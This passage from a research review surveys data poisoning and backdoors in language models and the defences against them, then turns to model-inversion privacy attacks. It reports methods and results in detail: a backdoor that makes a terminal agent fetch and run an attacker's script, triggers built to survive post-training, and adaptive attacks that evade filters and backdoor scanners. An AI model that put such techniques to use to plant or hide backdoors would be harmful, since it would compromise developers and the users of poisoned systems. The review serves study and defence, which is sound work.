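After post-training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on the same measure. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-stealing backdoor leaked more text than a handwritten attack did on a clean model. The false preferences and beliefs also persisted through post-training.

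In Zhang and colleagues' models, the backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive safety training. Safety training failed to remove backdoors in the "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), but those researchers had planted theirs by extensive fine-tuning after pretraining. Safety training may also not be the only reason Zhang and colleagues' backdoor disappeared. Their models often became incoherent when the trigger appeared, and the researchers suspect that the models were too weakly trained to learn such a complicated behaviour, since they had used only about 5% of the data available for a full training run.

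Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest amount of gibberish poison that would survive. The attack clearly worked when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000, so the two studies roughly agree on the amount needed, although only Zhang and colleagues tested a finished chatbot.

False beliefs are worrying because any user can encounter them without a trigger. In a study in *Nature Medicine* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack that put medical misinformation into the Pile, a public training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the hospital system whose researchers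 led the work, reports that popular medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models either. The team caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of known medical relationships. The check had a precision of 81.3%, so nearly one in five of its alarms was false.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A backdoor in an agent that operates a computer can do more damage than one that makes a model output gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn users' requests into terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, which the attacker could change at any time without tampering with the model again.

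The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then went through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The second was a family of ordinary file paths containing a particular company's name, so users on that company's computers could set off the backdoor themselves by asking for help with their files.

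The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if at least one try produced the malicious command. The table shows the results after all post-training.

| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% measures how often the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. An average success rate of about 8% per try could produce this figure, and about 0.35% per try could produce the 10.5%. Counting over 32 tries makes sense for an agent that many people use all day, since the attacker needs only one success, but it would exaggerate the danger to someone who met the trigger once.

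The poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a separate test set of ordinary terminal requests. When the trigger was removed from the attack prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries. Clean models never produced it, even with the trigger. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

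The form of the poison mattered a lot. All the results in the table come from documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as a technical manual might. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. At 4 billion parameters, these succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts with the file-path trigger and on none with the rare characters. The researchers suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from the prose, which clean post-training doesn't correct, but learns a way of responding from the conversations, which later training easily overwrites.

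Lower doses were far less effective. In single runs with the rare characters and the largest model, the success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%. It was 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, a slight rise that Hu and colleagues attribute to random variation between runs. The attacker's command was fixed text at all these doses, and they leave open whether a backdoor that adapts its commands to each computer would survive as well.

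### Constant counts and growing models

Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model barely changes with its size, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models are easier to poison. These results seem to conflict, because a model that is easier to poison should need fewer documents.

Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, including about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% dose. Only model size varied, and the attack's success rose with it. In Souly and colleagues' main runs, larger models also trained on proportionally more clean text. The extra clean text may dilute the poison, while a larger model learns more from each document. If these effects roughly cancel out, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays about the same. Dilution seems to be weak, though, since varying the amount of clean text fourfold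 had little effect on the attack at Souly and colleagues' two smaller model sizes.

The difficulty of the behaviour matters too. Training models to produce gibberish worked so well at every size that an advantage for larger models might not have shown up. Getting a model to run a particular command after three stages of clean training is much harder, so size could make a difference there. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. That amount of text reliably produced gibberish in a pretrained model, but it made the finished agent run the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a general estimate of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs.

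Larger models are not always easier to poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to a competitor. With 0.1% poison, preference for that company after pretraining rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest, although the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison because the researchers scaled the training data with model size.

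Their pretrained models offer some support for counting poison in absolute terms. The smallest model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% both saw between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The match is looser at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt stealing but saw no clear trend for the other attacks. The effect of model size probably depends on the behaviour, and no published experiment has used a model close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

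### The reply that laboratories filter their data

Developers filter crawled text before training on it, discarding duplicates, spam, text in the wrong language and pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. In these experiments, researchers added the poison after filtering, so a sceptic can reasonably say that much of it would never have reached a real model.

Graf and colleagues measured how often poisoned web comments would get into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On their own copies of the pages, they replaced comments with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the filters used for an open dataset called Dolma 3. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed all the filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives a 0.13% chance that a poisoning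 attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data.

The filters therefore removed about 94% of the poison that reached them, so an attacker has to do about 18 times as much work. But they weren't detecting the poison, since pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. The rates were similar because the filters assess whole pages and do not separate an article from the comments beneath it. An attacker can also run openly published filters in advance and adjust the text until it passes.

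Graf and colleagues combine their 0.13% with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Dividing 250 by 0.13% gives about 190,000. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts. But the two experiments don't fit together well. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, roughly 30 times shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on real websites, where spam protection might have blocked many attempts.

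Filters are likely to work best against the attacks that researchers find easiest to measure. Zhang and colleagues expect that a check for unpredictable text might catch gibberish but would probably miss a false claim in fluent English. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers do, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues' technical prose would also be difficult to filter because it is fluent.

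All these survival rates come from one open set of filters, Dolma 3's. The large commercial laboratories have not published comparable figures, so their filters could be much better or no better. It is fair to object to a headline about 250 documents by pointing out that laboratories filter their data, but outsiders can't currently check how strong that objection is.

### Tay, Pravda and protest poisoning

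People often cite Microsoft's Tay as an early case of poisoning through user feedback. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay posted some of these messages because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft attributed the messages to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system, but did not publish enough detail to show how much of the behaviour Tay had learned.

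The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to questions about those claims. Some answers cited the network's own pages, which suggests the chatbots found them through web search. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate and argued that chatbots use such sites mainly when reliable ones have little on the subject. The articles may also have entered training data, but audits of chatbots with web search can't establish that. Testing this would require turning search off and comparing the model with one trained without the articles.

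In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, an open protest that asks website owners to serve AI crawlers computer code with subtle mistakes in it. There is no public evidence that this has damaged a commercial model, and the experiments with 250 documents give little reason to expect that it will. Those documents all taught the same response to a trigger that almost never appears in clean text. Varied programming errors share no trigger, and a great deal of correct code contradicts them. They are closer to random noise, which, as Carlini and colleagues note, large models tolerate well.

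## Filtering data, detecting backdoors and repairing poisoned models

A developer can check the data before training, change how the model learns during training, or examine and repair the finished model. A defence at one of these stages does not replace defences at the others. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one phase rarely stopped an attack from another.

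### Provenance records and hashes

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed them. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping this record in an append-only ledger, where nobody can alter or delete an earlier entry unnoticed. It also recommends that anyone who revises a dataset sign the new version cryptographically, and that developers check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

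These measures assume that the data were clean when someone first recorded them. A valid signature or hash shows that a file is the one its publisher released. If the publisher collected poisoned pages before release, the file still passes every later signature or hash check.

The agencies suggest relying on consensus for web crawls, which have no trusted original. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This works better for images than for text, since most original writing appears in only one place. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor", and they advise against using web data if an organisation can't check it properly.

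Some of their other advice is doubtful. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that a backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text surrounds them. They also say that an abrupt change in a model's performance probably means an attack, and a gradual one probably means natural drift in the inputs. But a backdoor causes neither until somebody uses the trigger, and an attacker who adds poison slowly could cause a gradual decline.

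### Removing outliers

Data sanitisation means removing examples that look unusual before training. In the number classifier described earlier, two poisoned points at 20 moved the boundary from 5 to 6.5. Suppose the ten clean A examples all lie between 0 and 4. The developer removes any A example more than 5 away from the A average. The two poisoned points raise that average from 2 to 5, but they are still 15 away from the new average, so the filter removes them and the boundary returns to 5.

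An attacker who knows the rule can add five points at 9 instead. These points raise the average to about 4.3, which is less than 5 away from them, so the filter keeps them. The boundary moves to about 6.2 and the input 6 is classified as A again, so the filter makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) did something similar in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, using real data and five kinds of filter. Two removed examples far from their class average, one measuring distance in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class averages. A third removed examples far from their nearest neighbours. A fourth removed examples that a first model fitted badly, and a fifth removed those that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data.

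None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, because most took no account of defences. Koh and colleagues designed new attacks to evade the filters. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours, and looked for the most harmful examples that the other filters would accept. With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a set of spam and legitimate emails from Enron, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews from IMDB.

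The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The victims were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, and a person reading the poisoned examples might have noticed something odd. But the results undermine the assumption that harmful examples must look like outliers. Koh and colleagues also found that poisoned examples need not have a high loss, so a developer can't solve the problem by discarding the examples the model fits poorly.

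### Spectral signatures

The filters above look at the examples themselves. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look at what a network has made of them. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, run every example through the network and record its features at one of the later layers.
3. Subtract the class's average features from those of each example.
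4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) stands for its features and R̄ for the class average. The score is high if the example lies far out along v.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The method works because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label. Training therefore makes the network respond strongly to the trigger, which puts the poisoned examples far from the others along one direction in the network's internal representation. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

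They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. Before the removal step, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images in the runs they show. Afterwards, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on normal images stayed at 92% to 93%.

In one run, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A steep degradation curve helps the defender here, because removing most of the poison can leave too little for the attack to work.

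The method requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and removes one and a half times that number from every class. If the limit is too low, some poisoned examples remain. Even a correct limit causes many clean examples to be discarded if the developer doesn't know which class to suspect. With a limit of 500, the procedure discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 images, to remove at most 500 poisoned ones.

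It also requires the poisoned and clean examples to be far apart. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate them if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μ are the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, σ is a limit on how widely either group spreads in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, the distance is about 24.5σ. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the proof no longer covers them. Attacks can succeed at such low doses: in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), 1% poison was enough for a 100% success rate against models of computer code.

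An attacker can also make the two groups overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence against poisoned images whose features differed little from those of clean ones. The test identified the poisoned class for the defence and let it flag 135 of 800 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. The defence found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and at best about half, for one pair.

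### A filter that is right 99% of the time

A language model's pretraining data aren't divided into classes, and far less than 1% of the documents may be poisoned. Suppose 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
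|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | about 247 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept | 2 or 3 | about 99,000,000 |

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, so the developer would do better to discard them all. Losing 1% of the data does little harm if the loss is spread evenly, but much of the text removed by a filter that looks for unusual text may be in rare languages or on specialist subjects.

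Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, far more than the two or three that survive this filter. For 250 to survive, the attacker would have to plant 25,000. This improvement depends on the filter catching 99% of the documents this attacker writes. A developer can measure that rate only on known attacks, and an attacker with a copy of the filter can adapt to it. If the filter flags poisoned text no more often than clean text, 247 or 248 of the 250 get through, and the developer still loses a million clean documents.

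### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite every example before training, in the hope that the trigger or harmful content disappears, instead of choosing which examples to discard. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, their program finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. A separate model with 8 billion parameters is then instructed to rephrase the example without any malicious intent, using those texts as a guide.

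Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on sets of 800 examples, half of them poisoned. They used five published attacks that teach a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table compares rewriting with two other defences. CROW changes the training procedure so that the model's layers respond consistently to small disturbances, and CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the trained model generates text. The success rates are averages over all models and attacks, and the times are for one attack on the largest model.

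| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time for training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting guided by harmless texts | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting from instructions alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |

Rewriting adds 38.5% to the total time, but the developer does it only once, whereas CleanGen slows the model down every time someone uses it.

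To test whether rewriting made the models less useful, Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned them on a clean dataset and on a rewritten version of it, then ran seven standard benchmarks. With the rewritten data, average scores were unchanged for one model and up to 2.4% higher for the others. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so they would not show whether rewriting had removed the particular facts or style that a developer wanted the model to learn.

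The method also reduced the damage from poison without a trigger. The largest model originally complied with 2.1% of malicious requests in a safety test. After training on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, it complied with 72.0%. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4%, so rewriting prevented a little over half of the increase.

Halloran and Bhatt prove that guiding texts make a harmless rewrite more likely than instructions alone do, but their proof gives no minimum for the improvement. It also assumes that the guiding texts are harmless, so poisoned guiding texts would weaken the defence. Nobody designed the five attacks to survive rewriting. A trigger that is part of a document's subject matter, such as the ordinary file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments, might well survive, because a good rewriter would keep it. False claims are hard to remove for the same reason, and most survived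 rewriting in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to look for any backdoor in the model itself. Conventional malware scanners can search a model file for malicious code, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor consists of ordinary parameters and needs no such code.

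Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger of an image classifier. For each category y, the program searches for a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern p to put there. It minimises

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x. The first term falls as the altered images move into category y, and the second keeps the changed area small. In an unpoisoned network, a fairly large area has to change whichever category the program tries. If an attacker has planted a backdoor that leads to one category, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. The program flags any category whose mask is much smaller than the median. The developer can then add the reconstructed patch to clean images, keep their correct labels and retrain the model to ignore it.

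This test requires access to the model's parameters and some clean images, and it works only if the trigger is small. If the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole picture, the mask for the attacker's category won't be unusually small and the model will pass. An attacker who plants backdoors for many categories lowers the median mask size, so no single category stands out.

Language models are harder to search for backdoors because there is no short list of categories to try, and the defender may not know whether the backdoor produces gibberish, insults or a terminal command. The trigger may not be a fixed phrase either. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning lists attacks whose triggers are long templates, themes or cues in another language.

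### Pruning and clean fine-tuning

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The developer runs clean data through the network, removes the neurons that respond least, and continues training on clean data to recover any lost accuracy. Unlearning after an incident, by contrast, usually starts from training examples already identified as harmful.

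Fine-pruning needs the parameters and clean validation data, as *SilentCall* (2026) points out, whereas spectral signatures need the training examples, so a buyer with only the parameters can't use either method. Pruning also relies on the backdoor using different neurons from normal inputs. An attacker can train the backdoor into neurons that normal inputs also use, and removing those would damage the model. Liu and colleagues added retraining to fine-pruning for this reason, but clean training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' network partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, and those in Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents" survived safety training.

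Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to repair the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied harmless backdoors that made language models continue English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch in language. The researchers could suppress the behaviour by removing features from the residual stream, the main channel carrying information from layer to layer.

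A backdoor may also respond to phrases other than the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful responses triggered by words that were not part of the original attack. Teaching a model to ignore one reconstructed phrase could therefore leave other triggers working. But it also helps with scanning, because a scanner can expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

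### Scanning language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that exploits the tendency of poisoned language models to memorise the poisoned data. The scanner first gets a model to reproduce text from its training data and picks out fragments that recur. It then puts each fragment into a prompt and checks the model's next-token probabilities and attention heads for changes that the researchers found typical of triggers. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. The scanner outputs a ranked list of possible triggers.

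Users can run the scanner without knowing what the backdoor does. ICLScan, a rival method in the same tests, required full knowledge of the target behaviour, according to AI News. But the scanner requires the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026).

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. On models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies between answers, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

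Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. The exact rate matters when scanning a public repository. If 10 of its 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with this detection rate would find about nine. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models.

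The method also depends on memorisation and a fixed trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor that responded to a theme, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A scanner that starts from such samples has almost no information about the backdoor.

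Someone who can only query a model has weaker tools for detecting backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt and checking whether the backdoor appeared. Across six models, the backdoor appeared in 2.16% of steps, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The loop also raised two false alarms in 1,185 steps on clean models, a rate of 0.17%. Even a rate this low matters because a scan takes many steps. If the steps were independent and all models alike, a 100-step scan would expose a backdoor about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 15% of the time. In practice, the models varied considerably, and both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

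A scanner can also read the parameters without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the parameters. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, a token from the trigger ranked first. The researchers then tested an adaptive attack that kept the backdoor out of the layers the scanner reads. The scanner recovered none of the 16 triggers, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time in the eight models for which they report its success rate. In another eight, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual places in the network, but the scanner missed it because the method used only the highest score across all places. Better ways of combining the scores might recover some of these triggers, but cryptographers have constructed backdoors that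 no efficient test can detect.

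## How a classifier can be made to reveal its training data

The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a risk of stroke, and too much can cause severe bleeding. Researchers have built formulas that predict the dose from a patient's age, weight, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often publish the formula but keep the patient records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tried to run such a formula backwards to infer a patient's genes from their dose, which they called model inversion.

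### From a dose to a gene

The attacker in this study can run the formula but has no patient records. The attacker also knows how large the formula's errors usually are, how common each gene variant is, the target patient's dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The attack tries each possible variant t in turn and picks the one with the highest value of

P(t) · P(y | f(v, t))

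Here P(t) is the share of patients with that variant, v is the known background, f(v, t) is the dose the formula predicts, and y is the dose the patient takes. The second factor is high when f(v, t) is close to y.

Suppose 20% of patients with the target's background carry a marker, and the probability of taking the observed dose is 0.6 with the marker and 0.1 without it. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 carry the marker and 120 of them take this dose. Of the 800 who don't carry it, 80 take this dose. So 120 of the 200 patients on this dose have the marker, and the attacker's estimate rises from 20% to 60%.

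Fredrikson and colleagues used a public dataset from nine countries as a stand-in for private records. They fitted the formula to 2,644 patients and held back another 853. The attack guessed the VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model the researchers trained directly on the patient records to predict the variant did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model beat the 75% accuracy of always guessing the most common variant.

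### A fact about everyone or a leak about someone

This calculation works whether or not the target was in the training data. In the invented example, the estimate would be 60% for any patient with that dose and background. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) raises this as an objection. A correlation between genes and some observable trait holds for the whole population, so a model that has learned it also exposes people outside the training data. No useful model could avoid this, because any useful model generalises to new people. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that once the correlation is public knowledge, anyone can apply it to a person they have observed. On this view, the warfarin attack mostly recovered the known link between VKORC1 and dose, which was the reason doctors wanted the gene in the formula.

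Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, reply with a narrower measure of leakage:

advantage = P(correct | target was in the training data) − P(correct | target comes from the general population)

In the warfarin study, this difference was about 3 percentage points for VKORC1 and 1.5 for CYP2C9. It persisted on average when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the test on 100 other splits of the data. So only about 3 of the 22 points that the attack gained over guessing VKORC1 came from the patient having been in the training set.

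Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with someone who has no access to the model, but decided against it because a more accurate model would then count as leaking more even if it had only learned a general pattern. The comparison is still useful for judging how much an attacker gains. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares such attacks with imputation, filling a gap in a record from the statistics of other records. An attacker with a good collection of patient records could impute the VKORC1 variant and, judging by the directly trained model, would do slightly better than with the warfarin formula.

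Yeom and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage is greatest when the model's dependence on the sensitive feature is in balance with overfitting, the amount by which a model does better on its training data than on new data. The advantage vanishes as the dependence increases further. If the predicted dose depends very strongly on the marker, an attacker can work out the marker for everybody, so members of the training set are no worse off than anyone else.

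This measure suits a patient deciding whether to contribute records to a study, because it isolates the added risk of taking part. It is much less useful to a patient whose marker an insurer has just inferred, because about 19 of the 22 points are harm that staying out of the study would not have prevented.

Sometimes nearly all the risk falls on people in the training data. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked decision trees on the model-sharing service BigML. Decision trees sort people by a series of questions, and these were trained on surveys that included questions about infidelity and pornography. Each published tree showed how many respondents had followed each path. An attacker who knows everything about a respondent except one answer can find the paths that fit. If only one of those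 paths has any respondents on it, that path gives the missing answer. For people in the training data, every "yes" the attack inferred was correct, although it missed many people who had answered yes. It was much less precise for people outside the training data.

### Turning confidence into a face

Trying every possible value works for a gene with three variants but not for a photograph. A small black-and-white portrait has about 10,000 pixels, and no computer could test all the combinations. In the same 2015 paper, the researchers instead treated reconstruction as an optimisation problem. Their target was a classifier that recognised 40 people from seven photographs each and returned a confidence for every name. The attacker knows only the victim's name and proceeds as follows:

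1. Start with a completely black image.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence in the victim's name.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that confidence.
4. Repeat until the confidence stops improving.

Each round replaces the image x with x + λ∇f_y(x), where f_y is the confidence in name y and λ is the step size.

The researchers tested whether the reconstructed faces looked like the victims by showing each one to paid online workers beside five photographs. The workers could pick one of the five or answer that none matched. With the simplest of three networks, they were right 75% of the time, and when the victim was among the photographs, they picked the right one up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The other two networks gave blurrier faces, but the workers still did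 at least twice as well as chance.

The simplest network leaked the most because its weights are built directly from the training photographs. It has no hidden layers, only one weight per pixel for each person. Every training step adds a little of a person's own photographs to that person's weights and subtracts a little of everyone else's. Apart from their starting values, the finished weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training photographs, and the attack largely copies that sum back into an image. Hidden layers make the link between the photographs and the weights less direct.

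### Generators that keep the search realistic

*Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey of inversion research by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), explains that the method does badly on deeper networks and colour photographs. The small number classifier from earlier, with averages of 2 for class A and 8 for class B, shows part of the reason. Suppose it reports its confidence in B for an input x as 1/(1 + e^(5−x)). That is 50% at the boundary of 5, 95% at 8 and almost 100% at 20. An attack that only raises the confidence will keep going past 8, even if no real B example is near 20. If the attacker knows that genuine inputs lie between 0 and 10, the search ends at 10, which is at least a possible member of class B, though more extreme than average.

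Model inversion is harder when the input is an image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and most combinations of them look like static. A deep network assigns high confidence to many of these meaningless combinations, so the attack tends to find one before it finds a face.

In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Yuheng Zhang, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to supply the missing knowledge of what faces look like. It has two parts. A generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture, while a discriminator D learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. The attacker trains both on public photographs of other people, then searches for the z that maximises

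log f_y(G(z)) + λ·D(G(z))

The first term is high if the target classifier classifies the picture as the victim, and the second if the discriminator scores it as realistic. Because the attacker no longer adjusts pixels directly, nearly every picture the search produces looks like a face, and the classifier's confidence is needed only to indicate which face. According to Fang and colleagues, this was the first attack to recover colour images from deeper networks.

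The 2020 paper also argues that accurate models are more vulnerable, because attackers exploit a strong connection between a face and a name. In the 2015 experiments, however, the least accurate network gave the clearest faces. The two results needn't conflict, since the older attack searched pixel by pixel and worked best on a network that had more or less stored an average picture.

Some later attacks trained a separate generator for each target classifier, which took time and worked poorly if the public photographs differed much from the private ones. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek and colleagues, 2022) used a single ready-made generator against many classifiers. After the search, the attack randomly cropped and shifted the candidate pictures and kept those that the classifier still assigned to the victim. This removed pictures that the classifier had scored highly only because of an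 accidental arrangement of pixels.

IF-GMI, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adjusts the signals passing between the generator's layers. Adjusting them allows finer changes than adjusting z alone, so the attack can produce faces unlike those in the public photographs. If the signals changed too much, the search could drift back towards static, so IF-GMI limits how far they can move.

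In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why generators help so much. Realistic pictures form a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. The researchers found that the gradient of the inversion loss with respect to the pixels is surprisingly noisy, with much of it pointing away from this surface. Let g be that gradient and J the matrix describing how each number in z changes the picture. A small gradient step in z changes the picture by an amount proportional to J Jᵀ g. Any part of g at right angles to every change the generator can make disappears from this product. The generator therefore removes much of the noise and keeps the part of the gradient that alters the face.

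If this account is right, a model should be easier to invert when its gradients lie closer to the surface. Peng and colleagues trained models with this property and report that the results support the hypothesis. They also brought the gradients closer to the surface during the attack, without extra training, and consistently outperformed the best existing attacks. The risk therefore depends partly on the target model, not only on the quality of the attacker's generator.

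### Attacks that see only scores or labels

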